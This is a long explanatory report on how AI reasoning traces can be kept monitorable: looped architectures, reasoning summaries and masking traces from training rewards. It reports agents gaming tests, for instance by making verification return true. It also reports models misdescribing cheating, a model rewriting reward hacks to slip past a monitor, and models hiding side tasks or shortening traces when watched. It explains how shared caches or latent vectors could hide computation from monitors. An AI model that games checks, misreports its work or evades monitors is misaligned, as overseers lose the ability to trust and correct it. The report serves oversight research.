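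If this is accurate, Astra isn't reasoning through thousands of hidden vectors before each word. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't quantify the comparison. OpenAI also hasn't said how many layers Astra repeats, how many times it repeats them, or whether it was trained with more passes than the released version uses.

GPT-4 may also be a poor baseline for the models that came just before Astra. Sheffield and colleagues think those models could have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. Suppose GPT-4 had a depth of 10,000 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a depth of 7,000. Astra could then have a depth of 20,000, nearly three times Sol's, and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues think even a doubling would equal years of ordinary growth in depth.

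They say the public evidence is consistent with architecture being a significant cause of Astra's lower monitorability, though they call the cause unclear. The Stack reported in September that OpenAI was confident architectural changes hadn't caused the shift, but in the system card, OpenAI expresses that confidence only about the rise in controllability.

Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's November study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra links declining transparency to architectural decisions, training methods and efforts to cut computing costs, as well as to greater capability. This is compatible with the system card, because looping could help a model solve problems without writing out its reasoning and still not change how well it follows instructions about the trace. It is harder to reconcile with Korbak's statement that architecture didn't cause the drop in monitorability, unless architecture's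 effect on that drop was small.

### Is looping worse than adding layers?

People who are less worried about looping argue that only total depth matters. A 32-layer model that runs twice has as many steps between tokens as a 64-layer model that runs once. The looped model may be slightly easier to monitor, since using the same weights twice restricts what it can compute. On this view, Astra deserves no more concern than an ordinary model of equal depth.

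*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence on the effect of extra loops by scoring the same questions at different numbers of loops. In a stress test, chain-of-thought monitorability was lower with eight loops than with the default four on engineering, logic and science tasks. The paper tested whether weaker performance could explain the decline, since a model that does worse on a task may also write a less coherent trace. It found no significant correlation between changes in pass rate and changes in monitorability (−0.126, p = 0.493). Task difficulty and trace length didn't explain the decline either.

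The result for length matters because much of Astra's decline comes from shorter traces. It suggests that extra loops can make a trace less informative even when they don't shorten it. But on three other tasks, in which the prompt contained a cue, the trace's monitorability did not change substantially, while monitoring the model's actions became significantly less effective. The experiment supports concern about extra depth on some tasks. To find out whether looping is worse than adding layers, researchers would need to compare looped models with ordinary models of the same depth and ability.

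Other researchers worry more about how easily a developer could increase the depth later. In an ordinary model, every extra layer makes pretraining slower and more expensive, and the developer can't just add more once the model is finished. A developer might do most of a looped model's training with a few passes, then run it with more after little or no fine-tuning. OpenAI could keep Astra's loop count low now and raise it when a competitor releases a stronger model.

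This depends on whether extra passes keep helping. Huginn could use 64 passes, but some other looped designs become unreliable when run for more passes than they were trained with. The low loop counts in larger recent models suggest that a few passes may currently be the most efficient choice. Nobody has shown publicly that hundreds of passes work well in a frontier model. If they do, a developer could increase opaque depth with far fewer resources by adding loops than by adding layers.

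### When loops share stored values

Limiting the number of passes per token may not limit opaque depth over a whole response. A transformer stores vectors called keys and values for each processed token in a key-value cache, and reads them through attention when processing later tokens. A looped model can keep separate entries for every pass, but this takes a lot of memory, so Huginn's developers described a version in which several passes share the same entries.

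Suppose a model makes ten passes for each token but can store entries from only five. Pass 6 then overwrites the entry from pass 1, pass 7 overwrites the entry from pass 2, and so on. The first pass for the next token reads the entry that pass 6 wrote for the previous token, so a result from a late pass reaches an early one without appearing in the text.

The model can repeat this with every token. If each token adds about five passes to the chain, a 1,000-token trace could contain a hidden calculation about 5,000 passes long, even though no token gets more than ten. The model still has to write tokens to continue the calculation, but their content could be anything. Sheffield and colleagues therefore treat cache sharing as substantially increasing opaque serial depth, in proportion to the number of tokens.

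There is no public evidence that Astra shares its cache in this way. Pachocki's statement seems to rule this out if "the computation graph" covers a whole response, but not if it covers only one token. OpenAI could settle this by saying which it means and how the cache works.

An independent experimenter looked for signs of long hidden calculations by giving models lists of arithmetic operations with written reasoning turned off. In theory, a model with a shared cache could update the result as it read each line. Astra handled lists roughly four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol did. When the experimenter changed the operations to prevent statistical shortcuts, Astra's lead over the other models fell to about threefold. That is a large jump for a model whose depth has supposedly changed little, but the test doesn't show how Astra did it. Better training could also improve arithmetic without written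 reasoning, without any change to the architecture.

### Reading the hidden steps

Researchers can sometimes translate hidden steps into words. Looped models trained with varying numbers of passes are a promising case. They must be able to stop after any pass, so each intermediate state can be turned into a token. A developer could record the token the model would have written after each pass and give that record to a monitor.

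In an informal experiment with a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro, the predicted word was the same after every pass for more than 95% of tokens. A monitor could concentrate on the remaining tokens, where extra passes changed the prediction. But the monitor couldn't tell why from the change alone, and many of the changes affected only the phrasing. A record of one possible word per pass is much less informative than several sentences of reasoning.

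Coconut's vectors are probably harder to translate, since its training doesn't encourage them to represent the missing sentences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that the logit lens, which applies a model's final word-choosing step to its internal vectors, might still help. They leave the question open and treat the vectors as unreadable when calculating depth. CODI's vectors might be easier to interpret because they imitate the internal states of a model that reasons in words.

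Google DeepMind researchers have also reported that they can often understand what DiffusionGemma's vectors encode. Sheffield and colleagues, who note this report, welcome such work but doubt that it can fully replace a written chain of thought and expect it to become less effective as models grow.

When a model needs its written trace as working memory, a monitor reads the same text the model uses for its next step. Even a good translation of a latent vector is a copy that the model doesn't use. The translator can leave out an important detail without disrupting the model's reasoning, so the developer can't use the model's success to judge whether the translation is complete.

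### Pressure from competitors

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it set. If looping makes one company's model cheaper or more capable, its competitors have a reason to copy it and go further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked for an industry standard with careful technical specifications. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Pachocki has himself warned against a race into unmonitorability.

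The size of the competitive advantage is very uncertain. Wang and colleagues' gain, equivalent to about 1.5 times as much training text, comes from models far smaller than Astra. A group of policy researchers asked an informal sample of technical AI safety researchers how much more efficient unreadable vector reasoning would be by the time AI reached human-level generality. The median answer was ten times, but the answers varied hugely. One member of the group guessed that companies would probably abandon readable reasoning if the unreadable kind were more than about three times as efficient.

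The same group compared three ways of protecting monitorability. If companies would give up fairly little by protecting it, they could make a joint voluntary commitment to do so. If some companies would refuse, governments could require monitorable reasoning from sufficiently advanced models, or buy only models that have it. International agreements might be necessary if such rules would drive development abroad.

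An agreement to avoid the new architectures could do harm if it later collapsed. Companies might accumulate computing power for years while the agreement held, then apply all of it to those architectures at once. Capabilities could jump just as developers lost the ability to read the models' reasoning. The group's spokesperson considered this risk real, but thought readable reasoning was probably still worth trying to preserve.

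### Proposals for disclosure

Companies can't hold one another to a limit without knowing what the others have built. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks developers to report the opaque serial depth of their models and have outsiders verify it. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. They would also cover internal prototypes, because a company can abandon an architecture more easily before building a product around it.

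Developers could state each model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a named open-weight model, calculated by the same method, without publishing their designs. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 has a similar form, but outsiders can't check it because GPT-4's architecture is secret. With an open model as the baseline, anyone could calculate the baseline depth, and an outside evaluator could verify the multiple.

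The evaluator might do this by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false claims. This would work only if employees felt able to speak to outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, they had raised concerns that OpenAI's models might be gaining a new capacity to conceal their thinking. The researchers dispute the company's account of why it fired them. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information in violation of its policies, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

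Redwood Research also wants companies to share monitorability results regularly, for instance every six months, and let outside experts run their own tests. In a stress test, the model would try to complete a harmful side task without a monitor catching it. Testers would start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, then fine-tune the model to hide the task. The fine-tuning partly guards against a model deliberately performing badly in the test.

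Another check would compare a model's score without a written trace with its overall score. Suppose that in earlier models both scores rose by equal amounts. If a new architecture raised the overall score by three points and the score without a trace by eight, it would have moved an unusual amount of reasoning out of the written trace. This check could catch a problem that a depth figure missed, such as an ambiguity about the cache.

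Each company would also publish a policy on architectures that allow more latent reasoning. The policy would explain how the company identifies these architectures, what evidence would show that one doesn't reduce monitorability, and how the company weighs performance against monitoring. OpenAI has promised a limit on degraded monitoring but, as Gizmodo noted, hasn't explained it. A maximum depth could help define that limit, and OpenAI could apply the maximum before paying for a training run.

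The European Union already has a channel for some of this information. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and according to The Next Web, the EU's code of practice turns that request into a filing to the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. A filing to a regulator doesn't by itself inform competitors or the public, so it would not fully replace the reports that Redwood Research proposes.

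Depth reports would also miss some important changes. If one agent gave another part of its key-value cache, the two could communicate without text while their combined depth rose only slightly. Redwood Research therefore asks companies to disclose separately whether their agents exchange vectors or store shared memories as vectors. When a company deploys many agents together, a monitor could read every agent's trace and still miss what the agents told one another.

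## Showing users a summary instead of the raw trace

Developers can relieve the pressure to make traces presentable by showing users summaries instead. In 2025, Baker and colleagues suggested that an auxiliary model could write these summaries, so that the reasoning itself stays unrestricted. By then, OpenAI had been showing users summaries for about six months.

### From the trace to the screen

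Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a billing program whose tests are failing. The agent's reasoning trace includes a customer's name from the database, two wrong guesses about the bug and a remark that it could just delete a failing test. An internal monitor reads the full trace and the agent's actions, and can stop the agent before it deletes anything. A second language model, the summariser, also reads the trace and writes a short summary for the user. Filters check each summary for personal data and violations of the developer's policies, and the system withholds or rewrites any that fail. The user reads that the agent has examined the billing code and is testing a fix.

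The summariser now has to produce the polite, safe and brief text. The developer can penalise it for repeating the customer's name, and this training changes only the summariser's weights. The reasoning model is not rewarded for a presentable trace, so it has no new incentive to leave out the remark about deleting the test.

A developer could save money by having the reasoning model summarise its own trace. But the summary would then be part of that model's output, and training on a grader's score for it would adjust the same weights that produce the trace. Models also give unreliable accounts of their own misconduct. The Decoder reports that when AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited during cybersecurity tests, the models described their cheating as wrong in fewer than half of cases. When they did acknowledge the actions, they often presented them as permitted.

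Showing users a summary protects monitoring only if the monitor reads the raw trace. OpenAI lists universal monitoring of full trajectories, including chains of thought, among its internal security measures for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and in every internal deployment that uses tools.

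### OpenAI's reasons in 2024

OpenAI adopted summaries with its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that a hidden trace offers a chance to monitor the model, for example for signs that it is manipulating the user. For this to work, the model must be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". OpenAI also didn't want users to see an unaligned trace directly. Without that training, the trace may contain unacceptable content, so by this reasoning OpenAI had to hide it.

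OpenAI's post lists user experience and competitive advantage among the other factors in the decision. Competitors can train their own models on raw traces, so hiding the traces makes copying harder. OpenAI did not say how much each factor mattered, so the decision doesn't prove that concern for monitoring alone would have led a company to hide its traces.

In the same post, OpenAI reports that integrating its policies into the model's chain of thought was an effective way to teach it human values. That is hard to reconcile with a rule against training the trace to comply with policy. The deliberative alignment method, which OpenAI published a few months later, also fine-tunes the model on traces that discuss policy, so the 2024 statement describes OpenAI's rewards more accurately than it describes all its training.

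OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages and tried to make up for some of them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. It did not explain how it taught this. The method matters because a grader that checks whether an answer includes the trace's useful ideas has to read the trace.

Another disadvantage, which developers who built on o1 noticed immediately, is that customers pay for reasoning tokens they can't see. Willison called this frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. When the model gives a wrong answer after 5,000 hidden tokens, the customer has paid for text that might show where it went wrong, but can read only a summary.

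OpenAI still shows users a summary instead of the raw trace, which it now calls "protected reasoning". According to its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), users normally see final responses, reasoning summaries and the model's interactions with tools.

### Google and Anthropic change course

Google and Anthropic both showed more of their models' reasoning at first. Until May 2025, developers could read Gemini's raw thoughts in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models. Google then replaced them with summaries. In a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Massive Regression*, a user complained that the detailed thinking process had vanished. The thread had 105 comments by the time a developer started a separate one, claiming to have found many ways to trick the model into revealing its raw chain of thought.

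Anthropic displayed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it released the model in February 2025. With Claude 4 that May, it began using a smaller model to summarize long traces. Anthropic said at the time that about 5% of traces needed condensing and that the rest were short enough to show in full. Developers who needed the raw text could ask for special access.

A length threshold like this makes the display easier to read but does little to reduce the pressure to sanitise traces. If users see 95% of traces unedited, the company still has reason to care how those traces read. OpenAI's version hides every trace, which removes more of that pressure.

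Hidden traces are now common enough to hamper research, including Li, Hou and colleagues' comparison of harmful content in traces and answers. Anthropic's newer models can also skip reasoning without being told to. The Decoder reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning trace to show or summarise in 87% of the cases in which it cheated.

### What a summary can leave out

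A summary has to leave out most of the trace, and it can leave out important parts even if every sentence in it is true. In a trace reported by Baker and colleagues, an agent repairing a code repository noticed that the tests checked only one function. It wrote that a genuine solution would be "Hard", and that it could "fudge" by making the verification function always return true. A summary might say that the agent studied the tests and simplified the verification function, which would give a user no reason to suspect cheating.

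In their paper, Baker and colleagues condensed this long run by combining summaries with quotations from the trace and the code. A display summary could do the same, so that users see the model's own words at the points that matter. But someone would have to choose the quotations, and a company would often be reluctant to show the sentences most worth quoting.

Ordinary editing can also remove evidence. A good summary for a user leaves out ideas the model tried and dropped. But a monitor may need to see that an agent considered disabling a safety check, even if the agent decided against it.

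Summaries are also likely to omit a model's remarks about being tested, since customers have little use for them. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports that OpenAI searched the traces of six models for written suspicions that they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, such remarks appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of sampled sessions from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A researcher with only the summaries could conclude that a model behaved well without learning that it had written about possibly being tested.

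The summariser can also introduce errors. If it receives a trace of a few disconnected phrases, it may supply the missing logic to produce a readable paragraph, which makes the reasoning look more complete than it does in the trace. This risk grows as traces get terser, as GPT-6 Astra's have.

Even a perfect summary leaves out whatever the trace leaves out. In Anthropic's tests from April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in its trace in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. If a summariser kept four out of five of these mentions, people reading the summaries would learn about the hint in only 20% of cases for Claude and 31% for DeepSeek-R1.

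### How well a monitor could work from summaries

There is little direct evidence on this. OpenAI's monitorability suite has no condition in which the monitor reads a display summary. A developer could easily add one, since it has both the raw trace and the summary.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor reading raw traces catches 80% of cheating runs and clears 90% of honest ones, for a g-mean² of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor reading summaries might catch only 60% of cheating runs, because the summariser drops some sentences that reveal cheating, but clear 95% of honest ones, because the summariser also drops suspicious-sounding ideas that the agent abandoned. Its g-mean² would be 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. If a monitor that saw only the actions scored 0.45, summaries would provide a bit under half of the raw trace's benefit over actions alone. The true numbers could be much better or worse,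 and would depend on the summariser's instructions.

OpenAI's experiment with follow-up questions offers indirect evidence about summaries. The models' replies helped a monitor less than their reasoning did, which suggests that explanations written for a reader reveal less than the reasoning itself. This may apply less to a separate summariser, which would not be describing its own misconduct.

A study of copying points the other way. OpenAI trained two versions of the same student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student saw the exact reasoning traces, and the other saw what users see, including the summaries. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student with the exact traces usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it did better only when both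 students had the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less. OpenAI still thinks the results suggest that protecting traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills.

The visible material therefore seems to contain much of what a student needs to learn a task. The experiment didn't test the summaries alone, because the second student also had the answers and tool interactions. It also provides little evidence about monitoring, because a monitor looks for the step the model shouldn't have taken rather than the steps to a good solution that help a student.

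### Money, delay and leaks

Summarising adds a cost to every response with a trace, which is minor for a flagship model but noticeable for a cheap one. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a 10,000-token trace costs $0.10. A small summariser priced at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens would add $0.006, or 6%, to turn that trace into a 400-token summary. If the reasoning model were priced at only $2 per million tokens, the trace would cost $0.02 and the same summary would add 30%.

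The delay depends on when the summariser starts. At 100 tokens per second, the model takes 100 seconds to write the trace, and the user sees an empty screen for that time if the summariser waits until the end. If the developer has it summarise every 500 tokens, the first update appears after about five seconds, and the final answer needn't wait for the summariser. But an early update may report a conclusion that the model later reverses.

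A hidden trace can also leak, as the developer on Google's forum found. OpenAI tested this with automated attacks that adapt to the model's responses. It reports that attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKdiario. Leaks matter for monitoring as well as for copying, because a company that expects its traces to leak has almost as much reason to sanitise them as one that publishes them.

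### Access for outside evaluators

Hiding the trace from users also hides it from academics, journalists and rival companies, some of whom would look for problems that the developer missed or preferred not to report. The developer can still give selected outsiders access under an agreement. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood Research and METR investigated using transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wrote that not having these transcripts would have greatly hampered the work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

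AISI has had some of the deepest access. When it began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI gave it the chains of thought of the company's internal safety monitors, along with versions of the models that had certain guardrails removed. Reading the chains of thought let AISI find weaknesses in the monitors more efficiently. In 2026, it read raw traces from GPT-6 Astra to judge how legible they were.

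AISI has also complained that its evaluations became less effective and harder to compare when OpenAI temporarily asked it to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models, Exame reports. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid sending its protected reasoning to a competitor's system. But evaluators have far too many traces to read by hand, so they rely on models to read them, and restricting which models they can use limits what they can find out. The restriction also prevents AISI from using the same monitor for every company's models, so a difference between two companies' scores could come from the monitors.

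One of AISI's results shows why the choice of monitor matters. In a simulated security exercise, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. AISI points to the risk of correlated failures, meaning that models from the same family may have the same blind spots. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra might have accepted its predecessor's justifications because it would have reasoned the same way.

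OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor got worse, so the size of the effect is uncertain. One way to test AISI's suspicion would be to have a different company's model read the same traces, but OpenAI's restriction prevented that while it was in force. The result also complicates the case for raw traces, since here the extra text seems to have made a violation look acceptable. A summary might remove the persuasive details, or it might repeat the justification in a more confident tone. Exame notes that in other tests, reading the trace helped monitors find problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

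Access to traces depends on access to the models, which is voluntary too. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. OpenAI's refusal was not permanent, since AISI worked with GPT-6.2 Astra later that autumn. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, which makes it more important that someone outside the companies can check.

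### Pressures that a summary doesn't relieve

Baker and colleagues warned that it may be harder to find substitutes for cost reductions and capability gains than for displaying traces. A summary shortens what the user reads, but the model still writes every token of the trace and the customer still pays for it. The incentive to penalise length is therefore no weaker, and the summariser's own cost slightly increases it. Summaries don't help with latent reasoning either, because a summariser that works from text can't report a calculation the model never wrote down.

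A model can still learn that someone reads its trace, even if the trace is hidden from users. Infobae reports that in one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling GPT-6 Astra that its chain of thought was being monitored led it to write a shorter one.

User feedback can also make the arrangement fail. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 30% of responses whose summary mentions that the agent considered a shortcut, and to 10% of the others. If the developer uses these ratings to train the summariser, the summaries will mention fewer shortcuts. Users will then get a less accurate picture, but the internal monitor will be unaffected. If the developer uses the same ratings to reward the reasoning model, the reward will depend on the trace, because the summary is made from it. With one point deducted for each thumbs-down, attempts whose summaries mention a shortcut will score 0.2 points lower on average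 than the others. The model can avoid this penalty by no longer writing about shortcuts in its trace, whether or not it still takes them.

This can happen even if the developer asks users to rate only the answer, because a worrying summary may lower their opinion of the answer. To use answer ratings to train the reasoning model, the developer would have to collect them from people who saw the answer without the summary.

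## Keeping training rewards away from the trace

The usual way to protect the trace during reinforcement learning is to mask it. The training program removes the trace from each attempt and gives the grader only the model's answer, its actions and their results. A model that writes in its trace about deleting a failing test is not penalized for the thought, although it may lose points for deleting the test. Hiding the trace from users does not protect it if a reward still depends on what the trace contains.

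Several large developers have adopted versions of this rule. In March 2026, OpenAI described a commitment not to put direct pressure on the traces of its frontier models. In its September safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the company calls preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program", but adds that developers also need ways to audit alignment that don't rely on the trace. Google avoids training directly against its monitors. In its April 2026 risk update for the frontier model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does not train against monitors that read chains of thought or activations, with two exceptions: a choice about fine-tuning data, and a mistake that went unnoticed through the training of several models.

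### Where a trace can reach a reward

Developers train a model in many environments, each a set of tasks with its own code for computing the reward. That code might search the transcript for a final number, or send the model's output to a second language model that grades it against a list of criteria. If the programmer passes the grader the whole transcript instead of just the answer, the grader also scores the trace.

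Developers also need to mask traces when they train preference models. A preference model learns from comparisons in which people or other models choose the better of two replies, and it then scores new replies. If the judges can see the traces, they may choose the reply with the tidier reasoning. The preference model then learns to favour the kinds of answers that tend to follow tidy reasoning, even if it is never given a trace.

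Fine-tuning has no reward, but choosing the examples has a similar effect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts mention a shortcut in the trace, and a filter removes 40 of those 50. The share mentioning one falls from 5% to about 1%, and a model trained to imitate the remaining transcripts will learn to mention shortcuts less often. Anthropic reports that it screened some of the fine-tuning data for Mythos Preview with filters that could see the trace, which is the deliberate exception to its rule.

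A developer that masks every trace today may also still be passing on the effects of rewards it abandoned several models ago. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic calls this the main indirect incentive it knows of for reasoning to look a particular way.

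Developers also need a way to act on what a monitor finds without gradually training the model to evade the monitor. When Anthropic's monitors or audits reveal a subtle problem, its researchers build a small test that reproduces it and use that test to develop a fix. They take the training data for the fix from a different source and never check the fix against the original monitors while developing it.

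Anthropic tested how much repeated feedback from a monitor would help a model evade it. It took transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be less detectable. With one attempt, the model never got a hack below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to ten rounds of rewriting and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded for about 40% of the hacks. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically adversarial because it does not train against the monitor, but a developer that did would repeatedly give its model this kind of feedback.

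### The exposures at Anthropic

A technical error in Mythos Preview's training let reward code read the trace in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, or attempts at a task. These episodes were limited to office tasks, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases, a preference model received the trace. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

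Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other incidents. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's traces also reached the system that supervised its training, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

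The 8% error also continued after Mythos Preview. According to a reader's comment on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, it affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and a much smaller share for Claude Opus 4.8.

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding the smaller error in Opus 4.6. It expects such mistakes to become more likely as companies hand more of their engineering to AI systems, and more dangerous as the models improve. If a company can't be sure that training followed its plan, its safety tests may give false reassurance. Redwood Research also thanks Anthropic for its openness and notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on readable traces, so the company had less reason to prioritize protecting them.

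### What the exposure may have changed

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The most noticeable change was in ShadeArena, where Mythos Preview completed the hidden side task undetected about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long traces, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. On a similar private test, it did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting. Opus 4.6 was better than Mythos Preview at keeping a password secret over a long conversation, though no recent model did so reliably.

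Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview may be better than Opus 4.6 at controlling its trace while hiding a task, but that the ability is still weak. Since the same error affected Opus 4.6, comparing the two models can't show what effect the error had. Mythos Preview is also more capable, which alone could explain the rise in ShadeArena.

Anthropic also replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This suggests that it was not hiding useful information in its choice of words. The test would not reveal whether the model had stopped writing down thoughts it did not need to write down, which is the more likely result of penalising the content of a trace.

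Some uncertainty about these models' reasoning predates the disclosure. In its February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had not observed any importantly illegible or unfaithful reasoning, but that its tools for studying faithfulness were limited. METR (2026) reviewed that report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found several of the report's supporting claims weak and recommended a deeper investigation of obfuscated misaligned reasoning.

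Readers of Redwood Research's post disagreed about whether the exposure mattered. One argued that the trace was irrelevant to the reward in office tasks and similar work, because the grader only needed to check whether the model had finished the task. Another replied that a reward model might well penalise a stated intention to cheat, even if its instructions mentioned only the task. That seems plausible for a language model acting as a grader, but much less so for a program that compares a spreadsheet cell with the right value. Anthropic has not said how many of the affected episodes used each kind of grader.

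The share of exposed episodes fell sharply from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, so comparing them provides some evidence about the effects of exposure. The commenter who reported the two exposures says the reduction had no significant effect on stealth in ShadeArena or on tests of whether a monitor could identify the model's working. However, Opus 4.8 had less control over its traces than any Anthropic model had shown for some time. This would be expected if the exposure had taught earlier models some control, but the two models differ in other ways, and Opus 4.8 may have learned from transcripts of the affected models.

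### A similar error at OpenAI

Redwood Research criticised Anthropic and praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. OpenAI then built a system to detect training on traces, scanned its earlier runs, and found that some of its graders had read the traces. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, or recorded attempts, for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

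OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done much damage. Seeing the trace had no easily measurable effect on the scores the graders gave, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

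The reviewer mostly agrees and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare remarks. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score only in those cases. The model might learn to omit such remarks without changing its monitorability score, which measures other things. The reviewer puts the chance that the error suppressed remarks like these at about 3%. If it did, a monitor could probably still catch the model taking a harmful action, but OpenAI would have lost a warning about the model's goals.

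Published experiments can't easily rule this out, because training runs at large companies are so big. The reviewer thinks that even a tiny fraction of OpenAI's run could contain more reinforcement learning than almost any study of how quickly such training damages traces. The argument is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the reviewer miscalculates the share of attempts with a penalised remark as 1.5 in 10,000, when 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000.

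OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces. All but one exposed more samples to this pressure than the accidental error had in any released model. The experiments did not substantially change the properties OpenAI looked at, such as how confident the trace sounded. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties but expects other properties to change at different speeds, and would like OpenAI to test the effect on rare remarks about misaligned goals.

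### Finding a leak before training

Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of the exact text that reaches the reward function. If a fraction p of attempts expose the trace, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^100. The table gives this chance for the known errors.

| Error | Share exposed | Chance of seeing it in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 8% | 99.98% |
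| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Earlier error in Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |

Someone who knew that the trace should not be there would almost certainly have found the largest error in an afternoon of reading. But to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects 0.01% of attempts, they would have to read about 30,000 samples. Random samples also have to come from a run that has already started, so they may reveal a problem only after it has affected a model.

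A program can check far more attempts. Redwood Research proposes changing only the trace and checking whether the reward changes. Some graders give the same attempt slightly different scores each time, so the developer would need to compare any change with this variation. The test could miss a grader that reads the trace but seldom changes its score in response. To catch such a grader, a developer could put a unique string in the trace and block any environment whose grader receives it.

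Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in the Claude 4.6 models should have taken a few hours of work, and that one person could set up a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, but the work would cost very little compared with training a frontier model. One commenter also pointed out that automatic checks before release are routine in software development.

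### Spillover from training the output

Even with perfect masking, the effects of training on the output spill over to the trace. Redwood Research thinks this spillover and habits inherited from older models could plausibly affect monitorability more than OpenAI's small, accidental exposure of traces to rewards. It warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on preventing training on the trace.

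Some spillover happens because the same weights produce both the trace and the answer. If a model is rewarded for sounding careful and agreeable in its answers, it may start to sound that way in its trace too. This is more likely when the two resemble each other. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview occasionally writes something like its private reasoning in messages to users. Training those messages to be user-friendly could have the same effect on the private reasoning, making it less likely to reveal secrets.

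Spillover can also result from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. A high score reinforces both the answer and the trace, even if the grader saw only the answer. As an invented example, suppose a grader deducts half a point whenever the answer admits to a shortcut, and the answer admits it in 60% of attempts whose traces discuss the shortcut and 10% of attempts whose traces don't. The average deduction is then 0.30 points when the trace discusses the shortcut and 0.05 when it doesn't, so training will favour traces that leave the shortcut out.

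Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects spillover has already affected Anthropic's models. He guesses that they write down considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's training has in effect optimised against the trace. He thinks the models don't distinguish strongly between the space for thinking and the answer, and sometimes reason in the answer, where graders can see it. He also suspects their early training data includes examples of models that clearly did some reasoning without writing it down. He doesn't think the accidental exposures are the main cause.

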